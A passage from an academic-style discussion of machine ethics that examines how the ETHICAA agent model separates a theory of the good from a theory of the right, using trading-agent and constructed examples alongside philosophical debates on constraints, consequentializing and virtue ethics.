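Here $a$ is a set of actions, $w$ the initial situation, $w'$ the situation that would result, $vc$ the values promoted or demoted, and $mv$ the moral label. Under one of his rules, an action is moral if it makes another, highly moral action possible.

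Value supports have a slot for the resulting situation too. In Bonnet's example, any action that lifts an agent out of poverty promotes generosity. This one statement could cover giving money, finding someone a job and cancelling a debt, provided the artificial agent knows what each action leads to. A consequentialist would also compare each action with its alternatives, which these rules still do not do.

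The format for principles allows less than the designers' examples suggest. Cointe and colleagues give the simple principle that it is right to do the most desirable action that is at least amoral. Another example is to make the most profitable trade that violates as few rules as possible. But the model has no degrees of desire, so an agent cannot tell which of two desirable trades is more desirable. The principles listed for the market experiment avoid this problem by combining yes-or-no labels.

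In 2017, the ETHICAA project's researchers suggested that the split might also work in formal argumentation, which represents reasoning as arguments that attack one another. The arguments and attacks would express the theory of the good, and the criterion for accepting arguments would express the theory of the right. They knew of no work on whether the standard criteria could express a theory such as double effect. A more direct test of generality would be to encode the professional codes of several fields, such as medicine and journalism. Cointe and colleagues proposed this in the French article but had not yet done it.

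### Configuration and explanation

In 2016, Cointe and colleagues wrote that separate representations "ease" configuration by non-specialists. A year later, in the French article, they wrote only that such representations could make it easier. Bonnet lists readability for non-experts among the merits of declarative designs, but puts "easy" in quotation marks. None of them reports a study with users.

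This value support from the trading agents gives some idea of the difficulty:

```
~valueSupport(buy(Asset,_,_,_),"promote_renewable_energy") :-
    activity(Asset,"nuclear_energy_production").
```

With a little help, most readers could see from the line that buying shares in a nuclear producer counts against renewable energy (the `~` means "not"). Writing such a line is harder, because the writer has to know the exact names of the actions and activities and notice that the line covers buying but not selling. A useful study could ask fund managers to turn a written investment policy into value supports and moral rules, and compare their mistakes with those they make when writing a plain list of permitted trades.

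The claim about explanation has better support, because the trading program records which value an action supports and which label follows, and its final judgment includes the principle used to select the action. Cointe and colleagues left emotions out of the model so that people could check a decision afterwards by examining the reasoning behind it.

The agent can therefore fully explain a sale of Legrand shares. The company has an FSC label, so the sale supports environmental reporting, which is part of the value "environment". The sale is moral because it is in line with that value, and it is also possible and desirable, so it satisfies the principle for perfect actions. The agent would explain a purchase of Accor shares more briefly, by saying that it was profitable and no rule made it immoral. An agent with only a list of permitted trades could not explain this difference.

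Cointe and colleagues themselves trace the results back to the agents' settings. They do not show the program producing explanations or test whether people understand them. They also mention the perfect-action principle but do not explain what the top-ranked Aristotelian principle contributed to any trade.

### Finding where two agents disagree

An agent can use the same process to judge someone else's action. Written as a function, the process is

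$$A_r = F(CK, GK, RK).$$

An agent's contextual knowledge, $CK$, consists of its beliefs and desires. $GK$ is its theory of the good, and $RK$ is its theory of the right. If the judging agent knows any of these for another agent, it can substitute them for its own and run the process again. For this substitution, Cointe and colleagues rely on the agents' shared vocabulary.

A judging agent can use another agent's theory of the good to work out which actions are moral by the other's values and rules. For example, it could judge a physician by the medical code without being bound by that code itself. It would also need the physician's list of actions, because moral rules can refer to specific actions. The judging agent can also use another agent's theory of the right, applying the other's principles in the other's order. If this gives the same result as its own principles, the two theories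 of the right agree, at least in that situation.

In a constructed example, two programs called Iris and Max answer enquiries about flats to rent. Each has the goal of letting a damp flat today, and a prospective tenant asks about the walls. Both programs classify honest replies as moral and dishonest ones as immoral.

| Reply | Label | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the walls are damp | moral | no |
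| Say that the walls are dry | immoral | yes |
| Talk about the low rent instead | none | yes |

Iris and Max also have the same two principles. The duty principle approves any moral reply, and the desire principle approves any wanted reply that is not immoral. Iris ranks duty first and so admits the damp, while Max ranks desire first and so talks about the rent.

Iris applies its own standards and judges Max's evasion wrong. Its judgment stays the same when it substitutes Max's theory of the good, because the two theories are identical. When it uses Max's theory of the right instead, the evasion becomes the rightful reply. Iris can conclude that it and Max share values but rank their principles differently.

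The method does not always give one answer. Suppose Max also counts changing the subject as tactful, and tactful replies as moral. If Iris adopts Max's theory of the good, both the honest reply and the evasion satisfy her duty principle, and the desire principle breaks the tie in favour of the evasion. If she adopts only his theory of the right, she also chooses the evasion. Either difference is enough to explain Max's reply, so Iris cannot attribute the disagreement to only one of them.

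Cointe and colleagues ran a simpler test. In the Robin Hood program, Little John gives to Peter, and Robin judges this unethical. When they replaced Robin's beliefs with Little John's, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judged it ethical. The disagreement therefore came from a factual belief. They then replaced Robin's beliefs, desires and both theories all at once, but report no run in which they replaced only one theory.

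An agent that can only observe another's behaviour has much less information. In its 2018 report, ETHICAA acknowledges that an agent cannot tell from an "unethical" verdict whether the agents differ in their theory of the good, their theory of the right or their view of the situation. In one of the report's examples, Little John holds that stealing from the poor is immoral, while Friar Tuck holds that all stealing is immoral. Little John could watch Tuck refrain from stealing for years without learning that Tuck's rule is more general.

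### What the separation costs

A designer could stop an agent from buying EDF shares with one line in a list of banned companies. Giving the agent the moral reason takes five statements: EDF produces nuclear power, buying into nuclear power goes against renewable energy, renewable energy is part of the environment, acting against the environment is immoral, and immoral trades are not right. The longer version is worth writing when there are many companies, because it applies to every nuclear producer the agent knows about.

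But a designer can get any of these statements wrong or leave one out. If the market included a coal company and the agents had no value support about coal, the second principle would let them buy its shares whenever the price was rising, as it did with Accor.

The extra reasoning also takes computing time. Cointe and colleagues chose the number of agents partly to suit a laptop's limited power, and they do not report how running time grows with the number of rules, actions or principles. Bonnet names the complexity of the underlying logic and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty as general drawbacks of declarative designs.

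Errors can also arise in the step that combines the two theories. In the French article, Cointe and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a better action than `X` exists. If `X` passes a principle `PE1`, the rule counts another action `Y` as better when `Y` fails `PE1` and passes a principle `PE2` that the agent prefers to `PE1`. Suppose `X` is a merely profitable trade in Accor and `Y` is a trade in Legrand that is both profitable and moral. `Y` passes the perfect-action principle, but any trade that passes it also passes the less demanding principle that `X` passes. `Y` therefore does not fail `PE1`, so the rule does not count the Legrand trade as better.

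Taken literally, the rule makes both trades rightful if we set aside the Aristotelian principle. That would undermine the article's explanation that the agents chose companies like Accor only when no more ethical investment was possible. The last condition should probably have required `X` to fail `PE2`. The rules printed for Robin Hood do not have this problem, and the code that Cointe and colleagues ran may differ from the printed version. Checking only the agents' values, moral rules and principles would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the procedure that applies the ranking.

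## Moral theories that do not fit the two-part order

Even with that rule corrected, the program's order of steps would suit some moral theories better than others. The 2016 agent works out what is good and then uses the result to decide what is right, as do most of the tests Berreby and colleagues wrote. Many philosophers think morality does not work in this order. Some hold that certain acts are wrong however much good they do, while others explain the good in terms of the right. How much this matters for a design depends on how its second step uses the results of the first.

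### Murder to prevent two murders

Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, describes a man called Mac who can murder an innocent person, Jack. If he does not, Frank and Hank will each murder a different innocent person. Many people believe that Mac must not murder Jack, even though this means two murders instead of one, so they accept a constraint against murder. By the philosopher Douglas Portmore's definition, a moral view includes a constraint against a type of act if it forbids such an act even to prevent two or more other people from each committing a comparable one.

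A richer theory of the good can explain why Mac has no duty to commit a murder that would prevent two accidental deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, a consequentialist can hold that a murder is at least twice as bad as an accidental death. This does not help when the murder would prevent two other murders, because two murders are worse than one by any measure that treats all murderers alike.

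Even if the outcome with two murders could be ranked higher, no ranking works in a case that Nair bases on an argument by Campbell Brown. If Mary does not murder, John will, and if John does not murder, Mary will. Intuitively, it is wrong for either of them to murder. There are only two outcomes, one in which Mary murders and one in which John does. Suppose people ought to bring about the better outcome. If the outcome in which Mary murders is better, she ought to murder. If the one in which John murders is better, he ought to. If the outcomes are equally good, neither has a duty to refrain. The argument assumes nothing about what is good, except that one ranking applies to everyone.

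Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, nevertheless proved a theorem that seems to support the maximiser. They assume, among other things, that goodness orders outcomes transitively and that people ought to maximise it, and they show that some agent-neutral ranking (one that is the same for everybody) always gives the right verdicts. Their assumptions presumably exclude the case of Mary and John, since no ranking fits it.

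The theorem shows that a suitable ranking exists, but not that it is a believable account of which outcomes are better. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair argues that Oddie and Milne are mistaken and that constraints do separate consequentialism from other theories. His later paper outlines the argument, which uses cases structured like a prisoner's dilemma. The following constructed case shows how it works.

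Nora and Piet can each break one promise today. If Nora breaks hers, she prevents Piet from breaking two promises tomorrow, and if Piet breaks his, he prevents Nora from breaking two. The table shows how many promises each of them breaks in total.

| | Piet breaks today's promise | Piet keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Nora breaks today's promise | Nora 1, Piet 1 | Nora 3, Piet 0 |
| Nora keeps it | Nora 0, Piet 3 | Nora 2, Piet 2 |

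A constraint against breaking promises requires each of them to keep today's promise, whatever the other does. To get this result by maximising, a single ranking must put the outcomes in this order, with Nora's choice written first:

$$(\text{keep}, \text{keep}) \succ (\text{break}, \text{keep}) \succ (\text{break}, \text{break}).$$

The first inequality follows from Nora's duty when Piet keeps his promise, and the second from Piet's duty when Nora breaks hers. The ranking therefore places four broken promises above two. But everyone, including Nora and Piet, ought to prefer the outcome with two, in which Nora and Piet each break only one. Nair's principle of Unanimity holds that if every agent ought to prefer one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. A maximiser who accepts this principle must give up the constraint. Nair admits he has no quick argument for Unanimity, but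 it is hard to see what "better" would mean for someone who rejected it here.

### A separate ranking for each agent

Another response, called agent-relative teleology, lets the ranking of outcomes vary from one agent to another. On this view, outcomes in which Franz murders can be worse relative to Franz, while outcomes in which Jens murders are worse relative to Jens. Each ought to bring about the outcome that is best relative to himself.

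A designer could write this as a measure of badness for agent $i$:

$$D_i = k\,m_i + m_{\text{others}},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of murders that $i$ commits and $k$ is the extra weight on them. If $k = 3$, murdering Jack has a badness of 3 for Mac and refraining has a badness of 2, so he should refrain. If his murder would prevent four others, however, he should commit it. Most people do accept some threshold of this kind, though they would put it nearer to thousands of lives than to four. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. Infinity causes a difficulty of its own, because two lies are then no worse than one for an agent that cannot avoid lying altogether.

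The formula also fails if Mac can murder once now to prevent himself from murdering twice later. His badness is 3 if he murders now and 6 if he does not, so by the formula he should murder now, which is again wrong according to common sense. The encyclopedia's *Value Theory* notes that the ranking would have to be relative to times as well as agents, so that Mac's present murders counted for more than his future ones.

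Philosophers also dispute whether agent-relative value exists or is merely a technical device for getting the right verdicts. One reply explains it through preference, since a parent can reasonably prefer the safety of her own children to that of someone else's without thinking that the world as a whole would be better for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Christopher Howard objects that this account gives the wrong reason for refraining from murder, because it appeals to the agent's preference for clean hands rather than the value of the victim. Portmore answers with a view he calls Kantsequentialism, which combines agent-relative consequentialism with a Kantian theory of value. The victim's worth as a person can then explain why the agent ought to prefer not to kill him.

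Kieran Setiya proposed a form of consequentialism with one ranking of outcomes for everyone, which he says can capture constraints. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) reply that his theory misses some features of constraints.

### Why a prohibition principle escapes the objection

All these difficulties concern agents that maximise the good, such as a learner that minimises its total penalties or a program that applies act utilitarianism. The 2016 model does not have to work this way, because its prohibition principle does not add anything up. If Mac were an agent with that principle and a rule that killing a human is immoral, the principle would prohibit murdering Jack and permit refraining, however many murders Frank and Hank committed. The agent would still assess the good before the right, but it would not derive the right by maximising the good.

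The designer has to word the rule carefully, though. Under a rule about preventing murders, like the one in the fugitive case, Mac's murdering Jack and Mac's refraining would both fail, and an agent whose next principle is utilitarian would then murder Jack. The agent therefore respects the constraint only if the rule concerns its own killings and leaves it some other option.

A prohibition without exceptions may also be too strict. The encyclopedia's *Value Theory* describes a view on which killing one person to save one is unacceptable but killing one to save some larger number $n$ is acceptable. This view gives more weight to a life the agent would take than to a life it would save. A pass-or-fail principle can include such a threshold only if the agent also gives it the number of lives at stake, which the set of moral actions does not contain.

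### When value depends on what is right

According to some philosophers, an agent has to know what is right before it can know what is good. Rawls holds that interests have no value if people can satisfy them only by violating justice. One of his examples is the pleasure some people take in discriminating against others, which a utilitarian has to count even if other considerations outweigh it. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued similarly that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. Philippa Foot thought that people understand the "best outcome" only as what benevolence would favour among the actions that justice permits.

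A program cannot represent Rawls's view just by removing unjust actions at the end. Suppose a program decides whether a town's swimming pool opens on Monday or Tuesday. Ten residents from a minority group can come only on Monday, and a swim is worth 5 to each of them. Sixty other residents can come on either day, but each would enjoy it by 1 more if the minority stayed away. Opening on Tuesday gains 60 and loses 50, so a program that counts every pleasure chooses Tuesday. A prohibition principle would not change this choice, because the rules permit both days. To choose Monday, the program has to stop counting the pleasure that the sixty take in the minority's absence.

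This requires a judgment about justice before the program assigns the values. The moral evaluation function of the 2016 model can't take this judgment into account, because the five sets it receives include neither the principles of justice nor judgments based on them. A designer could add an earlier step that uses principles of justice to disqualify certain interests. The theory of the good would then assign values to the remaining interests, and the theory of the right would choose an action. The sequence would still run in one direction, though the agent would use the theory of the right twice.

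It suits Rawls fairly well. He derives the principles of justice partly from a "thin" account of the good, which covers things people want whatever else they want, and then uses those principles to limit the fuller account. This may be one reason to take seriously Garthoff's (2015) claim, in *The Priority and Posteriority of Right*, that two pairs of theses about the priority and posteriority of the right can all be true. Most philosophers think at least one of them must be false.

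A real loop is harder to program. Suppose an interest counts only if satisfying it is not wrong, and satisfying it is wrong if this thwarts an interest that counts. One neighbour wants to play the drums at night, and another wants to sleep. Answer set programming can express this directly:

```
counts(drumming) :- not counts(sleeping).
counts(sleeping) :- not counts(drumming).
```

The solver finds two acceptable sets of conclusions, one for each neighbour, and has no basis for choosing between them. With three neighbours in a circle, each of whom can get what he wants only by thwarting the next, no set is acceptable. If the first neighbour's interest counts, the second's doesn't, so the third's does, so the first's doesn't. A designer who wants a loop therefore needs one rule for choosing among several stable answers and another for cases with none.

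People can also do the revising before the program runs. The encyclopedia's *Consequentializing* describes a procedure in which philosophers adjust both their rankings of outcomes and their verdicts on actions until the two fit together. A designer could do the same with a draft theory of the good and a draft theory of the right, and give the agent only the finished versions. The agent could not then repeat the procedure when it met a new kind of interest.

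### Explaining goodness by reasons

Fitting-attitude accounts of value make the good depend on a deontic idea more generally. They take "desirable" to mean "what people ought to desire", not "what people are able to desire". Henry Sidgwick defines the good as what ought to be desired. T. M. Scanlon's account uses reasons instead. To call something valuable, for Scanlon, is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. The account is called "buck-passing" because it transfers the role of providing reasons from value to those other properties.

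These accounts are not very informative until someone specifies whose desires and which responses count. Reasons to dread something, for instance, show that it is bad rather than good. A further problem is that people may have a reason to desire a bad thing if someone offers them a large sum for desiring it, though the offer makes the thing no better. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason, and they disagree about how to tell it from the right kind. The encyclopedia's *Value Theory* compares it to a threat that gives a player a reason to cheat at a game without making cheating a correct move.

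If one of these accounts is true, a theory of the good rests on claims about what people ought to do or want. A program can still start with the good, because the order of computation need not match the order of explanation. A doctor takes a patient's temperature and then infers an infection, although the infection explains the temperature. Similarly, an agent can start with a stored statement that honesty is good and work out what to do from there, even if honesty is good only because people have reasons to be honest. The designer relied on those reasons when writing the statement.

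Scanlon's account affects how an agent should use its values, because it raises a risk of double counting. Suppose a program that adds up reasons counts the pollution of a river against a factory, and then also counts the badness of the pollution. For Scanlon, the badness is not an additional reason, so the program has counted the same thing twice. A weighted sum is open to this error, but the motivation and prohibition principles of the 2016 model avoid it, because one rule is enough for either principle and a second changes nothing.

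To follow Scanlon's order, a designer could also have the program store reasons and compute values from them. One option would be better than another if the right kind of reasons for choosing it outweighed those for choosing the alternative. Dargasz's agent already stores reasons and would be a natural starting point, though it ranks them rather than measuring them.

### Virtue before action

Virtue ethics reverses a different part of the order because it starts from a person's character, a settled tendency to notice, feel and act well. In many versions, a virtuous person has no complete list of goods to consult. Part of being kind, for example, is seeing that a friend who has gone quiet needs a visit, even though nobody wrote that down beforehand.

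The 2016 model uses general rules about values to stand in for virtue ethics. These rules label acts, so giving away a coin once, on a whim, gets the same label as giving one after thirty years of regular giving. Even a rule that mentions the giver's desires cannot represent a habit or how the giver acquired it.

Jakob Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) is closer to the original idea. His agents' virtues are dispositions to act, which change as the agents learn from experience. The agents learn to deal with problems of cooperation in a simulation where everyone does badly if each pursues only its own interest. An agent acts from the dispositions it has developed, without first labelling its options as good and then applying a principle.

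Training, however, reintroduces a theory of the good. Stenseke shapes the agent's dispositions with what he calls a eudaimonic reward, after Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, and the designer decides in advance what counts as flourishing. An Aristotelian could accept that virtue aims at a flourishing life, but would add that acting virtuously is part of flourishing. If the reward measures only food or survival, the virtues are just means to it. An agent trained this way would be an unusual kind of consequentialist, because it would act from its character, which was itself selected using a theory of the good.

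A reader of the 2016 program can find the rule that made an act generous, but the program has no character. Stenseke's agents have something like one, though it is harder to find a statement in them that explains a particular act.

### Rewriting prohibitions as rankings

Consequentialists have a general reply to theories that start from the right. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, takes whatever a non-consequentialist theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treats it as relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. Requiring agents to choose the best outcome under the new ranking then gives the same verdicts as the original theory. He argues that this works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

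A theory might hold that people ought to obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. A consequentialist version ranks every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below every outcome in which the agent does not. Lying is still wrong in this version, but because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome rather than because God wills obedience.

Permissions need more than one ranking. Suppose someone has two painkillers and could either take both to relieve her own pain or relieve the equally bad pain of two strangers by giving them one each. Common sense permits either choice, but a single ranking permits both only if they tie. The encyclopedia's *Consequentializing* describes a theory that uses two rankings. One adds up the benefits to other people, and the other adds up everyone's benefits but gives the agent's own ten times the usual weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative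 scores higher than it on both. If each relief of pain is worth 1, giving the pills away scores 2 on both rankings, and taking them scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Neither choice scores higher on both, so both are permissible. The weight of ten is arbitrary, but a designer could use the structure to represent acts that are good but not required.

Philosophers rewrite theories in this way for different purposes. Some want to keep what attracts them to consequentialism while avoiding utilitarian conclusions. Jamie Dreier thinks that a theory and its rewritten version are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply the mathematics of decision theory to cases where the facts are uncertain, but he does not believe that the new version explains why acts are wrong.

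Campbell Brown argues that some moral theories cannot be expressed as a ranking of options plus a rule to choose the best. For example, a theory might hold that in some tragic situations everything a person can do is wrong. But if the ranking is transitive, one of a finite number of options is always at least as good as the rest, so a maximiser always has something permissible to do. Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option loses to another. Brown denies that "better" can be cyclic. Dreier instead replies to Brown that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway.

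*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest does not take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one, so these two must tie. Offered only the medium and the small piece, she may take only the small one, so it must rank higher. No single ranking of the three pieces fits both cases. Someone could describe the medium piece as "not the biggest on offer" in the first case and "the biggest on offer" in the second, and rank the new descriptions. But if every option gets a new description in every situation, the ranking only restates which options are permissible in each situation.

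The 2016 model can represent the guest's manners without this trick, because a value support already includes a situation. The designer could write that taking a piece promotes politeness if the agent believes there is a bigger one. The agent reassesses the good for each set of options, so it doesn't need one permanent ranking of cakes.

### Two agents that make the same choices

A hypothetical example shows what consequentializing implies for inferring an agent's values from its behavior. Two programs, Vera and Otto, look for blankets for a night shelter. Each can take blankets from a warehouse without permission, buy them, or wait for donations.

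| Action | Benefit to the residents | Vera's value | Otto's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Buy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Vera's theory of the good counts only the benefit to the residents. Its theory of the right forbids taking things without permission and selects the best remaining action. Otto's theory of the good subtracts 10 if Otto takes something without permission, and its theory of the right selects the action with the highest value.

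Both programs buy if buying is available, and otherwise wait if waiting is available. They can differ only when taking is the sole option. Otto would then take the blankets, while Vera would have no permissible action. If Vera sets aside the prohibition when no available action satisfies it, as the 2016 agent does, Vera would also take the blankets.

So these choices don't show whether a program treats taking the blankets as a worse result or as a forbidden way to a better one. The two programs would choose differently at higher stakes, since Otto would take blankets worth more than 15 to the residents and Vera still would not. But a designer could set Otto's penalty above any benefit the programs will ever meet, and then their choices would always match. Their explanations would still differ if each program reported its reasoning accurately. Vera's would describe taking the blankets as the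 most useful action but a forbidden one, and Otto's would describe it as the worst of the three actions.

The difference also appears when a designer changes one part. If the designer gives both programs a theory of the good that counts only the residents' benefit, Vera behaves as before, but Otto starts taking blankets.

Uncertainty causes a further problem for Lazar's practical use of rewriting. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the warehouse's owner has not given permission. Otto's expected value for taking the blankets is $8 - 10p$, so it takes them if $p$ is below 0.3. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 10, it takes them only if $p$ is below 0.003. Both penalties produce the same choices from this list when the facts are certain, so Vera's verdicts in those cases do not determine which penalty to use. A designer who rewrites a prohibition as a penalty has to decide how much risk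 of a violation is acceptable, which the original prohibition may not specify.

### Which properties matter and how they weigh

Dietrich and List propose a different division that covers many theories with and without a consequentialist form. They describe a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given situation, and by how sets of those properties weigh against each other. In symbols, $N(x,K)$ is the set of relevant properties that option $x$ has in context $K$, and $\trianglerighteq$ is a relation that holds when one set at least matches another. The permissible options are those whose properties at least match the properties of every alternative:

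$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\},$$

where $[K]$ is the set of available options. For a utilitarian, the only relevant property is the total welfare that an option produces, and more welfare outweighs less.

They apply this to a case by Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by called Jim kills one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. A second theory also considers whether an option involves a killing by the person choosing, and ranks every option with that property below every option without it. On this theory, Jim should refuse. Killing the ten has the same property when the captain chooses, so it is impermissible for him. The theory therefore treats Jim and the captain differently using one list of properties and one way of weighing them, whereas agent-relative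 teleology needs a separate ranking for each.

The same properties can support very different theories. Suppose only rights violations matter. If an option with fewer violations is always better than one with more, the result is the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick described, and Mac should murder Jack. If only options with no violations are acceptable, the theory is much stricter and sometimes permits nothing. The cake example fits too, since politeness is a property that a piece of cake has in relation to the other pieces on offer.

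Dietrich and List's two parts do not correspond to the theory of the good and the theory of the right. A moral rule against lying contributes to both of their parts, because it makes lying relevant and counts it against an action. The ethical principles and their ranking belong mostly to the weighing. A designer using this scheme could therefore avoid the dispute over whether "do not lie" belongs to the theory of the good or the theory of the right, but would still have to specify how much weight a lie carries.

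The same moral verdicts can be described in more than one way. An egoist theory tells each person to maximise her own welfare. Dietrich and List can write this with different relevant properties for different people, so that Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Bob's when Bob chooses. They can also write it with one property for everybody, "the chooser's own welfare", and get the same verdicts. They compare this to science, where different theories can explain the same observations, and argue that anyone who cares about moral reasons should care which description is correct.

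The scheme leaves out a difference between Vera and Otto that would be visible if the good and the right were described separately. Both programs treat the residents' benefit and taking without permission as relevant, and both rank buying first, waiting second and taking third among the three actions in the table, so their descriptions are the same for those actions. A designer who had only this description could predict what both programs would choose, but not which of them would start taking blankets after a change to its theory of the good.
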